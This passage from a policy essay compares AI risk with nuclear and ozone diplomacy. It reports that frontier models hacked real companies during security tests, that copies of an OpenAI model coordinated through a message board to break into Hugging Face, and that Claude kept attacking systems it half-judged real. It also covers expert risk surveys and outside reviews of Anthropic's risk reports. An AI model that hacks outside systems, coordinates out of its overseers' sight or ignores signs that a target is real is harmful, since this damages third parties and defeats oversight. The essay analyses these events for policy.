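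Other AI companies had similar incidents. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test. Huo's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (2026) called the announcement "very brief and vague", and Meta did not name the victim. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the model stopped once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly took no information. Irregular, the firm that ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, says it told the AI companies concerned in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google said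 nothing publicly until a newspaper reported the break-ins in September.

OpenAI's case was different, because its models found their own way onto the internet. In July, copies of an unreleased model that were stuck on a very hard hacking test began leaving each other messages on a message board, and together they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained some private data. According to METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, about 1,200 copies used the message board and 700 joined the attack (Forlini, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). About a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot"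 for the company and for the world. A warning shot, in this sense, is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable.

### Why people read the break-ins differently

Many observers were not persuaded. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar of the security company Sophos treats the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment failures that long-established security practices could have prevented. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the Google case to human error. Irregular insisted that the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape". Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, asks whether Anthropic's disclosure was partly marketing, and one of the firm's analysts paraphrased the disclosure as a boast about beating OpenAI three to one.

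By the time Google confessed, people were joking about AI systems hacking companies. The programmer Simon Willison congratulated Gemini on having "finally caught up on Felony Bench", as if this were another benchmark. Yet Willison (2026) also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who worries that personal AI assistants connected through email and shared documents would have everything a computer worm needs to spread.

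In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. Researchers then showed fresh copies of the same model the evidence from the Mythos 5 case, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1 percent of its actions. In another experiment, the researchers replayed part of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote more often that the systems might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the planned attack only when a message stated outright that the target was live. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily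 on what Claude said it believed.

Both sides of this argument have a point, because most of the break-ins required both that somebody left a connection open and that a model used it to attack strangers. Security engineers naturally focus on the connection, and alignment researchers on the model. "It was only a configuration mistake" is a weaker defence in OpenAI's case and in one from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and that the model took unauthorised actions.

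The evidence also came to the public mostly from the companies that had caused the harm, unlike the evidence of fallout in 1954. Most of the victims who might have confirmed it are anonymous. METR and Redwood could examine only one week of the OpenAI affair. A foreign government that suspected American companies of exaggerating, or of hiding something worse, would have had no independent way to check.

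### When do warning shots lead to agreements?

A historical study of warning shots looked at nuclear accidents, damage to the ozone layer and pandemics, and asked why only some of them led to international agreements. It found five conditions that helped:

- an institution that already had the expertise and standing to bring countries together;
- clear attribution, meaning little doubt about what caused the harm;
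- harm that crossed borders;
- political incentives that pointed the same way in the countries concerned;
- solutions that were ready to use.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a cooling failure that its operators made worse. Hardly any radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people left their homes. A film about a similar accident had opened twelve days earlier. The American government rewrote its safety rules, and the industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other countries sent observers and improved their training, but they signed no treaty, because the accident had affected Americans and the United States could fix its causes alone.

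The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 sent radioactive fallout across much of Europe, and instruments at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government acknowledged the accident. Within five months, countries had agreed on two conventions, one on early warning and one on mutual help, through the IAEA, to which the Soviet Union already belonged.

The ozone layer is a better test of whether countries can act on a fear before the disaster comes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemical industry fought off regulation for a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol. They have since phased out about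 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

The hole had this effect because much else already favored a treaty. The UN Environment Programme had been preparing one for years. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes for CFCs and had switched to supporting limits on them. The Reagan administration, normally hostile to regulation, pushed for a strong agreement after the evidence convinced Secretary of State George Shultz. The Soviet Union joined too, with a clause that let it finish factories it had already planned. Governments signed on the basis of a forecast, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

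The break-ins of 2026 look much more like Three Mile Island than like the ozone hole.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Ozone hole | AI break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes, the IAEA | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | National institutes, but no body able to convene rivals and draft a treaty |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Strong, not yet proved | Which models did it, yes; why, disputed |
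| Cross-border harm | Negligible | Expected everywhere | Little that is publicly known |
| Political alignment | No demand for a treaty | Yes, after industry switched sides | Not between rivals |
| Available solutions | Yes, at home | Yes | For faulty tests, yes; for the models' behaviour, only partly |

The ready solution may even have reduced the pressure for larger changes. Irregular fixed its set-up, the companies tightened their controls, and the visible problem went away. American politicians did react, but not always to the actual events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article on the breach, describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced on 23 July. The bill names the breach as an example of the danger, but according to the article, the draft is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack. The bill's reporting duty exempts events during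 structured testing, so it would probably not have required OpenAI to report this one.

Five conditions drawn from a handful of cases are a rough guide at best. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had the same severity rating as Chernobyl and the same agency to deal with it, but produced only a non-binding plan. The ozone case also lacked a security risk that matters a great deal for AI. A country that gave up CFCs before the others lost some money, but it did not become easier to attack. In Jervis's terms, holding back alone was tolerable.

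### Would a worse disaster bring governments together?

Some people who fear AI hope for a disaster large enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. Others who share the fear find this hope grim and unnecessary. They think leaders have been slow to act because they have not been paying attention, and that smaller events such as the Hugging Face breach can change that. Unlike an oil spill or a terrorist attack, an AI catastrophe might kill the politicians along with everyone else, though experts disagree widely about how likely that is. Governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and politicians who understood the danger from AI would similarly treat it like the prospect of war.

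Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence are more pessimistic. They doubt that any warning shot will be sudden and surprising enough to change minds, happen early enough to be useful, and turn people against further AI development. If a terrorist used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never prove it, as the continuing argument over the origin of Covid-19 suggests. AI would probably also get credit for helping to find the vaccine. Military successes with AI would attract more money for it. Cyberattacks might become more common gradually, until nobody found them remarkable.

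A frightening event can become an argument for going faster, and this has already happened. Dodge and Hochberg treated the Chinese spying campaign of 2025 as a reason to race ahead, while Anthropic argued that defenders needed the capabilities that the hackers had used. An attack gives people an enemy to blame, and the enemy is easier to picture than the technology. If an American company lost control of its own model, there would be no foreign culprit, but a rival government could still blame American carelessness, just as many Western engineers blamed Chernobyl on a bad Soviet design.

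In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic cites the results as one reason to support a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to slowing frontier development. Optimists can point to this response, but it came from American companies after American incidents. If a warning reaches one side first, that side may only conclude that it is in danger of falling behind.

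### Fear of a bomb that nobody had built

The years from 1939 to 1945 are in some ways a closer parallel to AI than the Cold War is. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the following August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that it might lead to extremely powerful bombs. In March 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of one form of uranium. The figure was much too low, but it made the danger seem immediate. They could think of no defence except threatening to retaliate in kind, so they urged Britain to start work even if it never meant to attack anyone. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet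 programme.

Scientists in hostile countries can come to believe in the same unproven danger, as they did with the atomic bomb. They also persuaded their governments, as many AI researchers are now trying to do. But they mostly feared that the other side would get the bomb first, and the result was a race. By 1942 the German army had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war. Allied investigators found this out in late 1944, but the Manhattan Project carried on.

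Governments understood the stakes fairly well in 1942, which is awkward for the argument that they will act sensibly once they do. Unlike AI researchers, the physicists could also calculate the danger. That summer Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone, including the bomb's builders. This was much closer to the fear of losing control of AI than to the fear of a German bomb. Hans Bethe calculated that it was practically impossible, and the project went ahead without consulting any other country. Nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence, so either of two rival governments can dismiss the danger if it wants to.

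The Danish physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the rival powers to share a fear of the atomic bomb before it existed. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project early, because he thought an arms race would be much harder to prevent once the weapon was ready. They refused, and agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked anything to the Russians. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so he learned from his allies' silence that they meant to keep it from him.

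## How much do experts disagree about AI's danger, and does it matter?

Experts can disagree about how bad a disaster would be or about how likely it is. People arguing about AI often don't separate the two, and neither does "p(doom)", AI researchers' slang for the chance that AI will destroy humanity or do something nearly as bad. It was much easier to settle how bad a nuclear war would be. Physicists could calculate the blast and heat of a bomb, and by the early 1960s they had learned from hundreds of tests how accurate their calculations were.

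The likelihood of a war was a guess, even among men who had sat in the same meetings. Kennedy put the odds during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. When Joseph Nye and other scholars met the president's surviving advisers in 1987, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1962, recalled thinking that the chance was about one in fifty. Douglas Dillon, who had run the Treasury, thought it had been about zero.

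### The nuclear winter dispute

Some of the effects of a nuclear war were also in doubt. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations of how burning cities would affect the climate. Smoke would block most of the sunlight, and after a war of 5,000 megatons the land could cool to between −15 and −25 °C, a result they called nuclear winter. They thought that even 100 megatons might have severe effects if the bombs fell on cities.

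Their model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without oceans to supply heat or winds to move the smoke. Three years later Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, more like autumn, that could still ruin harvests. The results depended on quantities that nobody could measure without a war, such as how much of a city would burn, how high the soot would rise and how soon rain would wash it out. Scientists still argue about them. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would put much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed.

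Each government used the theory of nuclear winter for its own purposes. The US Defense Department told Congress in 1985 that a nuclear winter was possible, and that this strengthened the case for what it was already doing, including missile defence research. The Soviet government publicised the theory abroad while it continued to modernise its own missiles. But the dispute did little harm to arms control. The superpowers signed the INF Treaty while the scientists were still arguing, and Gorbachev later said that the predictions had spurred him to act. The scientists disagreed about how much worse a nuclear winter would make an already catastrophic war, and leaders could want to avoid such a war without settling that question.

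According to the CISAC commentary, nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than nuclear attack because AI's harms would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The comparison describes the uncertainty well, but a nuclear winter would have followed a nuclear war, which everyone already dreaded. There is no agreed event that would start an AI disaster. Experts disagree about whether such a disaster will happen and whether it would be extinction, a permanent loss of human power or a slow decay of public life.

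### What numbers do experts give?

On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger gave this as a personal estimate and also said that current models carry little risk. A Chinese report the next day, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, attributed the difference to Hubinger's worry about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself, a system Anthropic does not yet know how to align. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, added the condition "without proper safeguards", which would make it a different forecast. All three headlines give the 10 percent but omit the reassurance about current models.

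Larger groups have answered similar questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

| Who answered | When | What they were estimating | Answer (median for groups) |
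|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers given another wording | 2023 | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |
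| Hubinger | 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet researchers asked only about loss of control gave a higher median than those asked the broader question, which suggests that many of the answers were not very firm. The averages were higher than the medians, between 14 and 19 percent depending on the wording, because a minority gave very large numbers.

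The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that many people now expect this within a decade.

In a smaller survey published in 2025, Severin Field examined why experts disagree. Of 111 AI experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Hinton's argument that AI would seek power, and the least concerned experts knew least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are not worried may not bother to read them.

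Some critics think nobody should give such numbers. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes Hubinger's 10 percent as an expert estimate, although nobody has observed such an event and no field has a record of predicting one.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, makes a more constructive version of this complaint. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces you have not seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6, if none of the hidden faces has a star, and 4/6, if they all do. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from this sort of ignorance, so it may be more honest to give two numbers, one for what the evidence supports and one for what it leaves possible. Two governments could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to do, if one acts on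 the lower number and the other on the higher.

### The case for AI as a normal technology

Some experts reject the high forecasts because they disagree with the picture of AI behind them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work even after a new method has been invented and built into products. In their view, people can keep control of AI by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They worry about accidents and misuse but regard a takeover by misaligned AI as speculative. They also argue that concentrating control of AI to prevent a catastrophe would make society more fragile.

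Narayanan and Kapoor's view is mostly about what happens after a capability exists, so rapid progress on benchmarks does not refute it. AI that greatly sped up its own development would be better evidence against it, because an AI company can use a new model for research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it. A government that shares their view may still want an agreement on misuse, but it has little reason to hold back its frontier models.

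### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the exercise an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The eleven concerned participants were all specialists, whom the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended. For eight weeks they read, forecast and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

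A sceptical group and a concerned group estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the attention that politicians and the public began paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

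The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations, such as an AI system seeking power in a harmful way, or new lethal technologies. The concerned group cared more about whether alignment research succeeded. One of the best tests for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would raise the typical sceptic's estimate of the danger from about 0.1 to 1 percent, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. On average, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

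The expected change is small partly because a person's present estimate should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. In one of the researchers' examples, a sceptic starts at 1 percent and thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a finding that would raise this to 3.37 percent. Without that finding, the sceptic should drop to 0.41 percent, since 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 is about 1. Dramatic evidence that someone thinks unlikely therefore does little to narrow the expected gap, even if it would matter a great deal when it came.

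Even a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage would have raised the sceptics' median estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent, perhaps because they expected governments to react strongly. The break-ins of 2026 showed reckless hacking during tests, but they did not show AI copying itself to avoid shutdown.

Twenty-two people, half of them from one social network, cannot represent expert opinion. But their failure to converge is discouraging for diplomacy, because they had volunteered, had two months, and were not negotiating for a country.

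### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes its own judgements of how dangerous its models are. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as a blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's case in its *Risk Report* (2026) depends partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

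METR checked the argument that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They may therefore no longer consider the risk low after the next large gain in capability.

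This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had far more access for two publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

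Most of the evidence for that judgement is secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

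Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. These are good reasons to discount METR's reassurance but weaker reasons to discount its doubts, because a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish them.

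### What disagreement does to bargaining

A foreign government would have even less evidence to judge by than METR's readers. Anthropic withheld the evidence to keep it from competitors, and those competitors include the Chinese developers whom a warning would most need to convince.

A rival can also dismiss a warning as self-serving, as Molotov dismissed the Baruch Plan. Anthropic is easy to accuse of this because it sells the technology it warns about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a long defence by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who lists safety measures that cost Anthropic money. The defence is reasonable, because a warning is easier to believe when the speaker gives something up to act on it. But Amodei's examples include supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China, which look to officials in Beijing like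 attempts to hold China back.

When experts disagree this much, each government can choose the experts who suit it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An administration that believes this can cite the sceptics when asked to slow down, and Hubinger when it wants China to slow down. Officials can do this sincerely, since most people find experts more convincing when they already agree with them. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups expected to learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. If governments react the same way, Chinese leaders will pay more attention to worried Chinese scientists than to worried Americans.

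### Did the superpowers need an agreed probability?

The superpowers reached their agreements without settling such arguments. In a televised debate in 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling and the physicist Edward Teller disagreed about whether fallout from nuclear tests did serious harm. When Kennedy presented the test ban to the public in July 1963, he conceded that the number of children who would develop cancer might seem statistically small. Teller opposed the treaty, but the Senate approved it 80 to 19. In 1969 two American analysts, George Rathjens and Albert Wohlstetter, argued over how many American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Rathjens calculated that a quarter would survive, while Wohlstetter put it at a twentieth. The United States still signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

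People who give a low estimate of AI's danger can still take it seriously. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration called a 1 percent risk high. Another thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity. Sceptics and concerned participants also gave similar estimates for the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance of extinction or some other severe harm from AI, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent.

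The leaders of 1963 and 1972 were all picturing the same war, which could have started any day. Experts on AI disagree about both what the disaster would be and when it might come. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A government that shares the sceptics' view can accept that the danger is real and still see no reason to give anything up now to reduce it.

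## Are rivals as equally exposed to AI as they were to nuclear war?

Two governments could agree on how likely an AI disaster is and still refuse to hold back, if one of them expected the other to suffer most of the damage. The superpowers had this problem with nuclear weapons for about the first twenty years.

### How second-strike forces made exposure equal

When only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union was exposed to nuclear attack but the United States was not. Even after both had bombs, whichever struck first could hope to destroy the other's bombers and missiles on the ground and suffer little in return. Once both had second-strike forces, which could survive an attack and retaliate, neither could hope for this, and it mattered much less who had more warheads.

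In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon draws on the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling. He argues that the bomb was revolutionary because it let countries destroy an enemy's population without first defeating its army, not because of its sheer power.

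The United States was the first to have nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. In November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* began its first patrol with sixteen nuclear missiles, and the Soviet navy had little chance of finding it. In 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, on exposed launch pads. That September, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack in which a small force of American bombers would destroy most of the Soviet long-range weapons. He could not promise that none of those weapons would reach the United States. From about 1966 the Soviet Union put large numbers of missiles in hardened silos, and from 1967 it had submarines comparable to the American ones. That year Robert McNamara, still defence secretary, said publicly that neither country could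 attack the other without being destroyed in retaliation.

The superpowers were about equally exposed to nuclear war by the time they limited their missiles in 1972, but not when they signed the test ban in 1963.

### Who would suffer from AI?

Of the three harms that people fear from AI, loss of control is the most like nuclear war. A superintelligence that escaped its developers would be unlikely to stay within one country's borders. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out that an American superintelligence that nobody could control would be no better for China than an American victory. Both countries would be equally exposed even without second-strike forces, and countries with no AI industry would be exposed too.

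However, a government may fear losing control of AI and still want to build it first, if it believes that only its rival's engineers would be careless enough to let that happen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly because a healthy lead would let it slow down for safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan depends on China not attacking before the United States finished, and on the United States using its lead for safety.

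Misuse of AI by terrorists or criminals threatens both the United States and China, but unevenly. An engineered virus would cross borders, and Fearon thinks the two countries could have a common interest in keeping AI-designed weapons away from small groups, much as the superpowers came to agree that other countries should not get the bomb. But the damage also depends on how well a country copes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead afterwards. A government that believes it is more resilient has less reason to contribute to joint protection. Fearon also expects AI to spread propaganda and distrust, which so far has mainly harmed the more democratic countries. A government that already censors its internet may worry less about this.

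A decisive lead in AI would threaten only the side that fell behind, and the other side would want it. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute quotes a comparison of the two sides to the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. A government that expects to win that lead has no reason to hold back out of fear of this particular danger.

Rendall and colleagues argue that even a likely winner has reason to worry, because a race carries a "triple risk" of being overtaken, of war and of loss of control. A country that saw its rival about to gain a decisive lead might attack before it was too late, as states have done in past preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues also think states might not do so over AI, because the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Such complacency would make a government less likely to start a war, but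 it would also make it careless about losing control.

Both countries would suffer from a nuclear war or from losing control of AI, but only the loser of the race would be overtaken. A government that expects to win will therefore find the argument for restraint convincing only if it thinks the two shared dangers outweigh the benefits of winning.

### A game with invented numbers

How large the danger has to be depends on the stakes. A simple game with invented numbers can illustrate this.

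In a simple model, two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. A state scores 10 if it wins and −10 if it loses, and both score −100 if there is a disaster. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone, it causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise wins, so its average score is 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Racing alone is therefore better for that state than holding back only if p is below 10/110, about 9 percent.

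If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the gains and losses cancel out on average. But both are hurrying, so suppose the chance of disaster is a quarter higher, at 1.25p. Haste does affect safety in practice. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the RAND collection that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reserved the right to relax their safeguards if competitors did.

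| Outcome | State A's average result | p = 1% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B holds back | 10 − 110p | 8.9 | −12 |
| Both race | −125p | −1.25 | −25 |
| A holds back, B races | −10 − 90p | −10.9 | −28 |

When p is 1 percent, racing is best whatever the rival does. Both states race and get −1.25, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both held back, so this is Jervis's Prisoner's Dilemma. At 20 percent it becomes a Stag Hunt. Neither state wants to race alone, but if the other is going to race, joining in is slightly better than holding back. Holding back takes little trust with these numbers, since a state should do it if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the other will too. A state would hold back against a rival that was certain to race only if p were above about 29 percent.

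The two states may also disagree about p. Suppose one believes it is 5 percent and the other 15 percent. The first expects to gain 4.5 on average by racing alone, so it races. The second expects to lose 6.5 by racing alone, so it would hold back if its rival did. But it can see that its rival will race, in which case it expects −18.75 from racing and −23.5 from holding back, so it races too. The less worried state therefore decides the outcome for both. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines what happens to everyone.

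The states here disagree much less than real experts do. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' median forecast was far below the 9 percent line and the concerned group's was well above it, though both forecasts covered the whole period to 2100 rather than a single race.

Higher stakes make racing more attractive. If winning and losing were worth 50 instead of 10, racing alone would be worthwhile up to a 33 percent chance of disaster, and matching a racing rival would be worthwhile up to 67 percent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might reason this way about AI, accepting a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind.

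The game leaves out a great deal, including AI's commercial value and any chance to change course after seeing what the rival does, and it treats each state as a single player. But it shows that equal exposure to the disaster is not enough for restraint. In all these cases both states lose the same 100 in a disaster, and they still race if the danger looks small or the prize looks large.

### Would the loser still have its nuclear deterrent?

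A lead in AI is decisive only if the winner can ignore the loser's nuclear weapons. Fearon doubts that AI could make this possible. A disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. A smarter AI still could not deduce information it has no evidence about. For example, if a general tosses a coin in private to choose a route, no computer elsewhere can know the result before the order goes out.

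The defender could also make an attack harder by using decoys, cutting its control systems off from outside networks, or even keeping missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal. A perfect missile shield would face similar problems, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling bombs into the country.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which the United States cannot safely invade despite having a vastly larger economy and thousands more warheads. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. A country that grew enormously rich from AI would still have to compete with nuclear-armed rivals in this way.

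If he is right, the stakes assumed in the game are too high. If winning and losing were worth only 2, racing alone would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below about 2 percent. Countries would also have less reason to attack one another's AI projects.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, argues that a nuclear deterrent would probably only buy time for a country with weaker AI, because the country could not improve its forces fast enough to keep them safe. Fearon would answer that the leader is slow too, because it has to build and operate whatever its AI designs, and factories and armies take time to change. This seems right for the first few years of a lead, but it is harder to be confident that it would hold for twenty.

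The loser would also have plenty to fear short of conquest. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy notes that nuclear deterrence has never ended coercion or intense competition between states. Fearon says he has no considered view about AI systems that pursue ends of their own, so his argument gives no reason to be less afraid of losing control of them.

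Leaders may not believe Fearon in any case. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from AI, whether or not they are correct. A government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has as much reason to panic as one that is right. Soviet leaders kept building missiles in the 1970s because they doubted their own deterrent.

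### Not knowing who is ahead

Sarah Kreps, also in the RAND collection, argues that the most dangerous time is before anyone has AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. Governments then cannot tell how far their rivals have progressed or what they intend, so they assume the worst and may strike rather than wait to face a stronger opponent. Kreps considers this uncertainty more dangerous than the technology, so she recommends developing AI quickly and fairly openly, with published test results and visible use of computing power, so that each side can follow the other's progress. Advanced AI might then help prevent wars by simulating how a crisis would unfold.

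The game supports part of her argument. Suppose both states race at p = 1 percent, and each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects to gain about 2.7 from the race, compared with 0 from joint restraint, so neither wants an agreement. They cannot both be right about their chances, so better information would correct at least one of them.

Her historical evidence is less convincing. Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba to the deep uncertainty of the early nuclear years. But by the time of the Cuban crisis, both superpowers knew who was ahead, and learning that it is behind can make a country more reckless. Satellites had shown how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and in October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had far stronger nuclear forces. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles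 to Cuba the next year partly to make up the difference.

In his essay, Brundage takes the opposite view from Kreps on speed, because he thinks fast competition itself makes developers cut corners. Kreps concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage. Her argument is strongest for two countries that are already close in AI progress and would be relieved to learn it.

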